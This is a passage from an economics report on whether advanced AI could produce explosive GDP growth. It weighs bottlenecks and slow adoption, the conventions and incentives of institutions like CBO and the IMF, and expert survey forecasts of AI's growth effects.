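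Jones and Tonetti suppose that work someone could do remotely at a computer accounts for a third of GDP, which allows a rough estimate of this limit. If AI did all of that work for free and nobody moved to other work, output would rise by less than 20%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. If all the freed workers and other resources moved to other work, output would rise by almost 80%. Spread over ten years, these gains amount to between just under 2% and 6% a year. Cheap intelligence without robots could therefore produce a historic boom. These growth rates are far below 30% a year, though they leave out the effects of faster research.

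Robots could remove this limit, and AI could help to build them. Charles Jones described how AI might design and test better robots in simulation, and he thought that AI and robots together might eventually do every physical task. It is much less clear how soon that could happen. Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in general-purpose robots one of the more compelling reasons why growth might not explode, and they list the cost of robots as an open question.

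Land and energy would eventually limit even an economy full of robots. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even without more efficient use of land or energy. At 30% a year, that would take almost 18 years. But most of the sunlight falls where there are no solar panels, and the time needed to build power stations and grids could slow growth long before the supply of sunlight does.

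### Electricity, computers and the 2% trend

Earlier technologies took a long time to spread. In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2024) notes that American electrification began in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and finished in the 1940s. Farmers in the Wheat Belt began using tractors in the 1920s, but those in the Corn Belt took another 20 years to adopt them widely. Telephone companies needed nearly a century to replace their switchboard operators with machines.

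Rinehart expects artificial general intelligence within his lifetime and thinks AI could transform the economy, but says even a doubling of productivity would be groundbreaking. He doubts that businesses will reorganise quickly enough to exceed that, and argues that explosive growth requires "frictionless adoption", with no delays for permits or new production methods.

The evidence on adoption is good, but "frictionless" goes too far. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investing in AI workers and putting them to use would reduce growth only slightly. Much longer delays could prevent an explosion. For example, if AI raised output ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think even a slow transition would probably take no more than 30 to 40 years, but forecasts of how long full automation will take are hardly more certain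 than forecasts of growth.

Laws could slow adoption too. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got around both bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect rules on AI to be evaded about as much as nuclear arms control, because a country that broke them would gain so much. But they acknowledge that a visible disaster could make governments stricter.

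Rinehart also points out that the models give infinite output when AI does all the work, which he takes as a sign that they break down. He quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who said that growth of 20% a year for a decade would compress about 90 years of progress into ten, and that models become less certain the further they get from the conditions they were built for. This is a good reason to distrust a prediction of explosive growth, but an equally good reason to distrust a confident prediction that there won't be any, so it doesn't support the words "science fiction".

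A stronger historical argument is the steady 2% trend in American income per head. Someone who had predicted a lasting acceleration from electricity, antibiotics or computers would have been wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes an explosion unlikely from a typical new technology, such as nuclear fusion. They make an exception for AI because labour is the one major input that firms can't increase by investing more. AI that replaced workers would remove that limit, which no earlier technology has done.

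Growth also accelerated over longer periods, as Davidson points out. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He attributes this to a feedback loop in which higher output supported more people, whose ideas raised output again. The loop broke from about 1880, as families in richer countries had fewer children when their incomes rose. AI workers could restore it, since higher output would pay for more of them.

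The economist Michael Kremer found some support for this account in five regions that had little contact with each other until about 1500. By then, the more people a region had started with, the more advanced its technology was, as the theory predicts. But five regions are a small sample, and estimates of ancient output are very uncertain. Many economists see a single jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of a long acceleration. Davidson also notes that simple models fitted to the long record imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year.

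Davidson took seriously one objection about timing, that if an explosion were close, some large part of the economy should already be growing very fast. The economist William Nordhaus tested for early signs of an explosion in seven kinds of American data. Five showed none, and the other two pointed to an explosion around 2100. In 2021 these results made Davidson more doubtful about explosive growth before 2040, although the data ended in 2014, before today's AI systems existed.

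### How much weight the arguments leave

Slow adoption and weak links are good reasons to expect ordinary growth in a baseline that ends in 2030 or 2036. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws that conclusion from Charles Jones's recent work. The evidence on adoption is enough by itself to justify leaving 30% growth out of a central forecast.

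The likelihood of explosive growth over a longer period depends partly on the elasticity, the share of tasks people will keep and how hard it is to build robots. Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, though he says he spent very little time on the question. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent an explosion. But if each of the nine had an independent 10% chance of preventing it, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did.

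Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are related, since AI good enough to overcome one would probably help with others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% is unreasonably low. They also warn against high confidence, because they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report, also funded their review.

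Giving explosive growth no weight at all would require a much stronger argument, showing both that people will always keep some essential tasks and that the gains from automating everything else will be small or slow. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines never take over the last 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year. But with their elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output could first rise as much as 150-fold if all resources moved to the remaining tasks. A 150-fold rise within 19 years would mean average growth of more than 30% a year.

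None of these arguments shows that explosive growth couldn't happen. Charles Jones, who did much to develop the weak-links argument, calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth (Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*). The case for giving an explosion no weight is strongest in a central bank's three-year forecast, because factories, power stations and robots take time to build. Those delays don't justify leaving it out of a projection to 2060, and growth explodes by then even in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation.

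## Do incentives and conventions keep official forecasts near consensus?

Bottlenecks and slow adoption are economic reasons to leave explosive growth out of a forecast. Forecasters may also leave it out because their institution's conventions don't allow for it, or because an unusual forecast could damage their careers. The conventions explain much of the similarity between official baselines. The evidence that career concerns affect forecasts is weaker, and politicians who want a different growth figure usually want a higher one.

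### How the IMF and CBO put a forecast together

The IMF builds its *World Economic Outlook* from the bottom up. A team of economists for each country, called the country desk, forecasts that country's growth using shared assumptions about variables such as oil prices and interest rates. The research department adds up the forecasts and checks them for inconsistencies, such as total exports that exceed total imports. It then sends the figures back to the desks for another round.

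The IMF's country desks each forecast their own economies, which works well when the news differs from country to country. A technology that changes every economy at once is harder to include in these forecasts, because no single desk is responsible for it. The economists who follow Portugal would have little reason to add several percentage points to its growth forecast unless those who follow Spain did the same. The research department could give every desk a common assumption about AI, as it does for oil, but in April 2026 the IMF still left AI's direct effect on productivity out of its baseline.

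The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) covers one country and can settle on a single number for AI. It uses a model of the short-run economy for the first five years and estimates of economic capacity for the last five, according to the *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar*, a presentation by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits. CBO's forecasts for the later years, when AI should matter most, therefore depend on its assumptions about labour, capital and total factor productivity.

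CBO also shows its work to outside economists before publishing it. For its advisers' meetings in autumn 2025, CBO (2025) scheduled 15 minutes for two of its economists to present their method for forecasting TFP growth, 15 minutes for Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London to respond, and 15 minutes for Seth Carpenter of Morgan Stanley to discuss the preliminary forecast. CBO completed the forecast about a month later. Such review catches mistakes, but it probably also favours numbers that other economists find familiar. The advisers couldn't have blocked a bolder forecast, because CBO alone is responsible for the result.

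By convention, CBO also assumes that current laws will stay in place. In early 2009 and early 2017, many private forecasters raised their growth forecasts because they expected Congress to pass a stimulus or a tax cut, but CBO had to wait until the law passed. It likewise can't assume that Congress will speed up permits for power stations or restrict automation, though either could change how quickly AI affects growth.

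### The most likely, the middle and the average

The Federal Reserve forecasts the most likely outcome, while CBO forecasts the middle of the range, the point that growth is as likely to exceed as to fall below. CBO (2023) points out in a review of its own forecasting record that the two differ when the possibilities are lopsided. A chance of explosive growth would make the possibilities very lopsided.

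Calculating the middle requires an assumption about how much ordinary growth varies. CBO's forecasts of average growth over five years have typically missed by 1.2 percentage points, so the table assumes that ordinary growth follows a bell curve around 2% with that spread. It also assumes that explosive growth means growth of 30%.

| Chance of an explosion | Most likely growth | Middle of the range | Average |
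|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

If CBO's economists believed there was a 5% chance of explosive growth, their own convention would require them to raise their forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points. They now attribute a boost of that size to AI, but they explain it by adoption and don't mention explosive growth. Even if they put the chance at 25%, their forecast would remain below the White House's 3.0%.

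Comparing the Fed's growth forecasts with CBO's is a rough way to check whether CBO sees a large chance of a boom without saying so. CBO forecasts the middle of the range of possible outcomes and the Fed forecasts the most likely one, so if CBO saw a large chance of a boom, its figures should be higher. American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* puts the Fed's forecasts for 2026 to 2028 at 2.3%, 2.0% and 1.9%, and CBO's at 2.2%, 1.8% and 1.8%, which are lower every year. But the Fed's forecasts can include expected changes in the law, and the period ends in 2028, so the comparison reveals little about views of the 2030s.

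### Uncertainty bands and past mistakes

CBO measures the uncertainty of its forecasts by how wrong earlier ones were. In February 2023 it expected growth to average 1.9% over five years. Based on its errors since 1976, it gave a two-thirds chance that the average would be between 0.6% and 3.1%. Those errors reflect oil shocks, the financial crisis and the pandemic, but no explosive growth, so better AI alone can't widen a range calculated this way.

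Showing only two thirds of the probability hides the possibility of explosive growth just as well. In the example, a 5% chance of 30% growth raises the top of a correctly drawn two-thirds band only from about 3.2% to 3.4%. A 95% band would reach 30%, which would be accurate, but few members of Congress would find it helpful in writing a budget.

### The rewards for agreeing and for standing out

The standard theory of why professionals follow each other comes from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein. They considered managers whose employers can't directly observe their ability. Good managers tend to notice the same real evidence, while bad ones react to noise. A manager who is wrong alone therefore looks incompetent, whereas one who is wrong along with everyone else may just have been unlucky. As a result, managers may ignore their own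 evidence and copy others.

An economist with an unusual view of AI could face the same problem. But herding changes a forecast only if the economist would otherwise have published a different one. Someone who thinks explosive growth has a 5% chance would still put 2% growth in the baseline without any career concerns, because that is the most likely outcome. Herding matters much more for someone who thinks an explosion is more likely than not. It might also discourage economists from publishing a bold upper scenario, if colleagues would mistake it for a prediction.

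Another theory predicts that forecasters will move away from the consensus. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum assumed that employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. A forecaster who turns out to be right gets publicity, but shares it with everyone who made the same forecast.

Suppose 100 forecasters all know that growth has a 95% chance of being 2% and a 5% chance of being 30%, and that those who predict correctly share the publicity equally. If they all predict 2%, each can expect less than 1% of the publicity. Someone who switches to 30% has a 5% chance of getting all of it, so their expected share is about five times as large. Others will switch until about five of the 100 predict 30%, when both forecasts bring the same expected publicity. The spread of forecasts then matches the probabilities,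 even though all the forecasters hold the same beliefs about growth.

Laster and co-authors found some support for this in Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly survey of private US forecasters. Independent forecasters, who probably gain most from being in the news, tended to stray furthest from the consensus, while banks and industrial companies stayed closer to it. Incentives can therefore produce a few outliers among private firms even if they keep official forecasts near consensus.

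Yet Goldman Sachs, Vanguard and BlackRock all stayed far below 30%. Their economists may think explosive growth is very unlikely. Publicity may also be too weak a motive at firms whose clients pay for reliable advice, especially when nobody can check the forecast until 2035.

### Forecasts made in private

If fear of public embarrassment kept forecasts near consensus, economists should stray further from it when the public can't see their work. The Federal Reserve's Tealbook is a fairly good test, because it contains detailed staff projections for policymakers that the Fed keeps confidential for several years.

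CBO compared its two-year forecasts with the Fed's, using the staff's confidential Tealbook forecasts for 1979 to 2017 and the policymakers' published medians after that. The forecasts of real growth were similar and about equally accurate. Both institutions tended to forecast too little growth in the 1980s and 1990s and too much after 2000. Publicity can't explain why the Fed staff's confidential forecasts went wrong in the same way as CBO's public ones, though the staff could still worry about what their bosses would think.

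Anonymous forecasts look similar too. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, publishes individual answers without names. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* (September 2025) found that CBO's projection of private spending closely followed the survey's median. This is a weaker test because many participants also publish forecasts under their own names and may give the survey the same numbers.

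Shared information is enough to explain much of the agreement. CBO, the White House and private forecasters all use the same official statistics, so the same events surprise them. In early 2021 all three expected inflation of roughly 2% in 2022, but it was 8%. Staying close to the consensus can also be good forecasting, since research CBO cites suggests that an average of many forecasts is often more accurate than a single one.

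### Missed recessions and missed booms

The best-known evidence that forecasters rarely predict large departures from normal comes from recessions. *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (2001), by the IMF economist Prakash Loungani, covers private forecasts for 63 countries in the 1990s. The average forecast predicted only two of 60 recessions a year in advance.

Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Loungani extended the study in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018). They counted 153 recessions from 1992 to 2014, defining a recession as a year in which a country's economy shrank. Private forecasters had predicted five of them by April of the year before. The IMF's forecasts were almost identical to the private ones and missed the recessions about as often.

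Forecasters miss nearly every recession a year in advance partly because, by convention, they publish the most likely outcome. Economies shrank in about one in ten of the years studied, so economists who can't tell which years will be bad will forecast growth every year.

The convention doesn't explain why forecasters lowered their numbers too slowly as a recession approached and underestimated its depth until the year was almost over. By then they had the evidence but were reluctant to act on it. The paper also found that forecasters missed strong booms, so the problem was caution about large changes in either direction.

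Forecasts of American productivity show the same slowness over longer periods. CBO's review describes three turning points:

- Around 1974, growth in output per hour fell from 2.8% a year to about 1.5%. Most forecasters expected the old rate to return and predicted too much growth.
- In 1997, it rose to more than 3% a year and stayed there for nearly a decade, as technology improved faster and firms invested heavily in computers. For several years forecasters predicted too little growth.
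- In 2006, it slowed again, averaging 1.4% a year until 2022, for reasons that economists still don't fully understand.

The second case most resembles a boom caused by AI. A forecaster who kept assuming 1.5% annual productivity growth when the actual rate was 3% would have underestimated output per hour by about 7% after five years. CBO says economists can easily identify such changes only several years after they happen. The first official figures can also be badly wrong. In January 2009, they showed that the US economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 0.5% in the third quarter of 2008, but the revised figure is 2.1%.

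Forecasters would therefore probably recognise an AI boom late. But they were late before because they trusted the recent past, which made them too optimistic in the 1970s and too pessimistic in the 1990s. Those errors give no reason to think they are always too pessimistic about technology.

In 2014 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office also found optimism in the IMF's forecasts. They were about as accurate as private ones, but tended to predict too much growth during crises. The IMF's forecasts for countries receiving exceptionally large IMF loans also tended to be too optimistic. A high growth forecast makes a large loan look easier to repay, so the IMF's interests may have pushed those forecasts up.

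### The comparison with solar power

People who expect official forecasters to miss an AI boom often compare them with the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Through much of the 2010s, the main scenario in its annual *World Energy Outlook* showed annual solar installations levelling off, but they rose from less than 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023. The IEA raised its starting point in each new edition but again projected little growth from there.

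The IEA replied that its scenarios showed what would happen under existing or announced policies and were not forecasts. CBO's assumption about current law is a similar convention, and readers may likewise mistake the result for a prediction. The solar case also shows that an institution can repeat a large error for years while its analysts follow their method correctly.

The comparison fails for growth in the whole economy. Solar installations were already growing very quickly when the IEA projected that they would stay flat, so an analyst could have done better by extending the trend. Extending the trend in American income per head gives growth of about 2% a year. Solar power also started as a tiny part of the energy supply, so it could grow by a quarter or more in a year while the world's total electricity use grew by only a few percent.

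AI investment is a much closer parallel to solar panels. It has been growing fast from a small base, and the IMF repeatedly underestimated it. The solar record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI investment will soon level off, but it is weak evidence about whether that investment will cause explosive growth in the whole economy.

### What depends on CBO's number

CBO's forecasts determine how large the deficit looks, so both parties have an interest in them. The AI boost in CBO's forecast could be worth several hundred billion dollars in 2036 (Fortune, 2026). *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (The Irish Times, 2025) describes one set of CBO projections in which federal debt rises from about 100% of GDP to 156% by 2055. A larger AI boost, adding an extra half a point a year to productivity growth, would limit debt to 113% without any spending cuts or tax rises.

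That alternative shows that CBO was willing to publish a favourable productivity scenario, although half a point is modest. The choice of baseline is sensitive because a politician who wants a tax cut could cite the 113% figure and say the country can afford it.

CBO's low figures are awkward for an administration that promises faster growth and wants lower interest rates. When CBO forecast 1.4% growth for 2025, a White House spokesman said the administration's policies would "prove the forecasters wrong" (Fortune, 2025). The economy grew by 2.0% that year, so CBO had been too pessimistic.

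The administration's own predictions did worse. Its economists had projected growth of about 4% a year from 2025 to 2028, according to CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* (2026). Lawder and Cowan report that officials also suggested in early 2026 that first-quarter growth could exceed an annual rate of 6%, but the tracker puts actual growth for the quarter at 2.0%.

CBO also faced criticism from outside the government. Days before its February 2026 outlook, an opinion article in RealClearMarkets (2026) told Congress to treat CBO's projections with great caution, saying its forecasts of corporate tax receipts had missed by an average of 18% a year since 1983 and accusing it of ignoring how lower tax rates encourage investment. A much larger AI boost would have pleased such critics but given people worried about the debt a reason to call CBO reckless. A small number close to other forecasts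 is the easiest to defend against both sides. This may have influenced CBO's choice, but that is a guess about motive, and CBO's reasoning about slow adoption could have produced the same figure.

The White House forecast is better evidence that political pressure explains little. An administration has a strong incentive to promise fast growth, and this one credits AI with part of the growth it expects. Yet it forecasts GDP growth of only 3.0% a year, the same as the average from 1953 to 2019. It expects output per hour to grow by 2.9% a year, compared with 2.1% over that period. The White House notes that the country last kept up such a pace from 1948 to 1963. GDP growth is still no higher than average because the population is growing more slowly.

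No direct evidence shows that any of these institutions prepared a scenario of explosive growth and then suppressed it. The IMF's workshop and the Dallas Fed's chart are evidence against suppression, since economists there could discuss extreme outcomes openly.

### When caution is right

Caution is sensible when a government will spend money based on the forecast. Suppose Congress budgets for ten years of 3.0% growth and gets 1.8%. Output ends up about 11% lower than planned. If taxes took the same share of GDP, the government would collect roughly $1 trillion less than expected in 2036 alone, based on the revenue and deficit figures in CBO (2026). If Congress instead plans for 1.8% and gets 3.0%, it has a windfall to spend or return to taxpayers. It may have cut useful programmes in the meantime, but that is usually easier to reverse than a decade of extra debt.

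Cautious forecasts also have a better record than promises of a break from the trend. The table shows errors in real growth forecasts since about 1980, taken from CBO's review. A positive average error means the forecasts were too high on average. The typical error gives large misses more weight than small ones.

| Measure, in percentage points | CBO | White House | Blue Chip average |
|---|---|---|---|
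| Average error over two years | About 0 | 0.3 | About 0 |
| Typical error over two years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Average error over five years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Typical error over five years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Successive administrations have been the most optimistic and slightly the least accurate. The comparison isn't entirely fair to them, because part of their optimism comes from assuming that Congress will pass their proposals. Even CBO and the private forecasters predicted slightly too much growth over five years, which doesn't suggest a habit of leaving out good news. *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, from the commentary blog libertylensecon, criticises heavy reliance on single-number forecasts but accepts that CBO's short-run projections generally compare well with others.

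This record is strong evidence for trusting a forecast of 2% over one of 4% in an ordinary decade. But it covers only the years since the late 1970s, when American growth never came close to 30%, so it can't show how well CBO's methods would work in an economy where AI did most of the research. Forecasters who expected no break from the trend were right in most years, but the most useful warning comes from the late 1990s, when productivity sped up and they took several years to accept it.

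## Do forecasters outside these institutions expect faster growth?

If career worries or institutional conventions were keeping official forecasts low, people outside those institutions should expect faster growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this with a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the American public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The median forecast for 2030 was growth of 2.5% a year in each of the first three groups and 2.4% among the public.

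The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 studied AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations. Most of the accurate forecasters, or superforecasters, had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

Karger and colleagues put the typical baseline of government agencies and private forecasters at 2.0% annual growth for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. They compared the median forecast of the economists they surveyed with nine published forecasts for 2025 to 2029, and only the White House's was higher, at 2.8%. The economists were more optimistic than most institutions, but only by about half a percentage point. Most of them expected US growth to stay near its average of 2.4% a year over the previous five years.

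### If AI could do most human work by 2030

Respondents also forecast growth under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and completes half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it completes almost all programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.

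In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer-service agent, and writes books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person. This is close to transformative AI as defined here, except that the scenario doesn't specify the economic effects, which respondents estimate themselves.

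The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median growth forecasts, first with no scenario specified and then assuming rapid progress.

| Group | 2030, no scenario | 2050, no scenario | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
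| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The 2050 figures are a much better guide than the 2030 figures to what respondents think the AI in the scenario would do to an economy. The 2030 figures are averages for 2025 to 2029, but AI has until the end of 2030 to reach the abilities in the scenario, so most of that growth would come before such AI existed. The 2050 figures cover 2045 to 2049, some 15 years after machines would have overtaken people at most work, and the economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year for that period. The United States last had a decade of growth above that rate from 1992 to 2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

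In the slow scenario, where AI disappoints, the economists' median growth forecast is 2.0% for both dates, about the same as the institutions' typical medium-run baseline. The economists give this scenario a 39% chance.

In their written explanations, economists mostly attributed expecting so little growth from such capable AI to slow adoption, as with electricity and computers. Others cited shortages of power and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Some thought rapid progress might itself reduce GDP, through social unrest, a catastrophe caused by AI or people leaving work in large numbers.

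This last possibility affects the headline figure. If AI advances rapidly, the median economist expects the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and labour productivity to grow by 4.0% a year. GDP would grow more slowly than productivity because fewer people would be working.

The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all these obstacles. A few questioned whether American GDP would still mean much in such a world, or whether the United States would still exist.

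### The upper end of the forecasts

Medians and central forecasts don't show extreme possibilities, so Karger and colleagues also asked for a high forecast that growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding. The next table gives the answers for 2050 with rapid AI progress. A quarter of each group answered at or above the figures in the "top quarter" columns.

| Group | Central forecast, median | Central forecast, top quarter | High forecast, median | High forecast, top quarter |
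|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 15.9% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 11.9% |
| General public | 4.5% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 11.1% |

A quarter of the AI experts, about a dozen people, expect growth of at least 10% a year if AI progresses rapidly, far above the upper scenarios of the World Bank and Goldman Sachs. A quarter of the AI experts also see at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of roughly 16% or more, about half the threshold for explosive growth. Both forecasts assume rapid AI progress, a scenario that most respondents consider unlikely. When no scenario is specified, the median high forecast for 2050 is 5.0% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts, close to what Goldman's most favourable case implies.

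The survey didn't require respondents to say what might happen in the most extreme tenth of cases, so even their high forecasts may not reflect a 5% chance of explosive growth. The survey is good evidence that few respondents expect explosive growth, but it doesn't show how many would put the chance at 5% or at zero.

### What the forecasters disagree about

In 2025 Tom Cunningham, lead author of the study that measured AI's feedback on its own development, argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They combined the forecasts by drawing a scenario at random, using the economists' probabilities, then an economist, and then a growth rate from the range that economist considered possible. Growth rates drawn this way vary for four reasons. For economists' forecasts for 2030,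 the shares of the total variance are:

- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario;
- 16.1% from disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario;
- 4.9% from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur;
- 0.3% from disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are.

Only the second and fourth shares measure disagreement, and the second is more than 50 times the fourth. Economists' own uncertainty is larger than either.

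Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario, so they had to merge the slow and moderate ones. This weakens the method, because if one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, their disagreement about AI counts as disagreement about economics. However, 5.6 of the 16.1 percentage points come from the rapid scenario alone, and that is still almost 20 times the 0.3%. The conclusion therefore holds even if all the rest is really disagreement about AI.

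The 0.3% is so small partly because economists think growth would be similar across the scenarios. Suppose one economist gives rapid AI progress a 5% chance and another gives it 25%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If it raises growth from 3% to 30%, they differ by 5.4 points. The decomposition therefore applies to economists who mostly expect AI to have moderate effects. Disagreement about the pace of AI progress would explain much more of the gap between one of them and someone who expects explosive growth.

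It also suggests that better AI systems alone won't do much to change economists' growth forecasts. In February 2026, 54 economists on a separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Their median probability for rapid progress was 20%, twice that of the economists in the main survey, but their median forecast for growth in 2030 was the same, at 2.5%. This is weak evidence because the panels contained different people.

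### How much this says about institutional pressure

Academic economists don't have to defend CBO's baseline, and superforecasters earned their title by being accurate, yet both groups expect moderate growth. Institutional pressure therefore can't fully explain why official forecasts are moderate. At most, it might explain some of the half-point gap between these respondents' forecasts and the typical baseline, but methods such as CBO's could also explain that gap.

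The groups are less independent than they appear. Economists at universities and central banks learned the same growth theory and know the same 2% trend. Some respondents may have worked for official institutions, since the rules allowed government economists to take part. The AI experts' and superforecasters' agreement is stronger evidence because fewer of them share that training. But all the groups saw the same charts of past growth while answering, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled forecasts towards the historical trend.

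A different survey suggests how strong that pull could be. For *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight mental tasks, how widely people would use it and how much more productive it would make them. They fed the median answers into a growth model, which put GDP in 2030 about 8% above its path without AI. That would add roughly 1.3 percentage points to annual growth from 2024, bringing it to about 3.3%, compared with the 2.4% that the public forecast directly in the first survey. The model's estimate may be higher than people's answers imply, but people may also expect more from AI than they are willing to put into a growth forecast.

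Selection is another problem, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and less cited than those invited, and just two came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the results, but no adjustment can correct for opinions that affected whether people took part. For example, AI company staff who expect to automate most work within a few years may have had little interest in an eight-hour questionnaire.

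The rapid scenario also combines advances in mental work and robotics, which may not arrive together. Respondents who departed from its wording usually imagined faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They may have been forecasting growth in an economy where physical work still limited output. If so, their 3.5% forecast is for a less demanding scenario than the one described.

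### Fifteen per cent a year by 2030

The IMF's workshop note gave no growth rate for its runaway scenario. Anton Korinek, who helped organise the workshop, published a paper with Charles Jones and others five months later, in September 2026. It includes a comparably extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic.

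The calculation starts with a multiplication much like Acemoglu's. In the middle scenario, "substantial change", the TFP gain is roughly 0.6 (labour's share of income) × 0.30 (tasks AI affects) × 0.40 (the part of that work people do with AI) × 0.45 (the saving), or about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than TFP, because automated work needs machines and firms add about 14% to the country's capital stock.

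In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. This is consistent with the 15% annual growth rate at the end of the period because nearly all the gain comes after 2027. Spread evenly from 2024, the gain would add just under 5 percentage points to annual growth. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

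This result shows that a task-based model can produce double-digit growth if AI takes over enough work quickly enough, but not that such growth would last. In the model, the share of tasks AI affects and the share of that work people do with AI both follow S-shaped curves, so the boost from adoption has to fade as the curves flatten. The model stops in 2030, before that slowdown would appear.

Automated research contributes very little. Korinek and colleagues assume that research receives a fixed share of GDP, so if GDP is 32% higher, research spending is too. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but the stock is only 0.6% higher by 2030. They note that the model omits important feedback between research and automation and can't generate explosive growth, and they call their estimate of the effect of automated research a likely lower bound. Korinek also helped write the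 paper on explosive growth across many sectors, so he knew what that feedback could do when he left it out. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it ends in 2030.

Anthropic benefits if people believe that AI will transform the economy, which is a reason to examine the scenarios' assumptions closely. The authors attach no probabilities to their scenarios, say their views are not necessarily Anthropic's, and include a modest case in which GDP is only 1.6% higher by 2030. The 15% figure follows from assumptions about how fast AI improves and spreads, so readers who reject those assumptions can also reject the figure.

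### What AI investment implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, starts instead from what technology companies spend and examines how productive AI must be for that spending to make sense. One author is a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and the other works at the investment firm Point72.

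Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. The authors put their total for 2024 to 2027 at $2.45 trillion, using company forecasts for 2026 and the authors' own estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. If equipment lasts about four years, $155 billion a year is enough to maintain $620 billion of it. Spending $2.45 trillion over four years makes sense only if the companies want about 2.7 times as much equipment. In the authors' model, that means AI has become 2.7 times as productive, a jump large enough for them to call it a boom.

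One boom raises GDP by only about 5% by 2030, because AI starts as a small part of the economy. The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030. AI's cumulative boost to GDP by 2030 is 5.4% with no further booms (the "moderate" outcome), 19.7% with one ("transformative") and 58.2% with two ("singularity"). The paper also gives annual averages, but it divides the totals by seven years without compounding, so its 8.3% a year for the singularity is about 6.8% as a compound rate.

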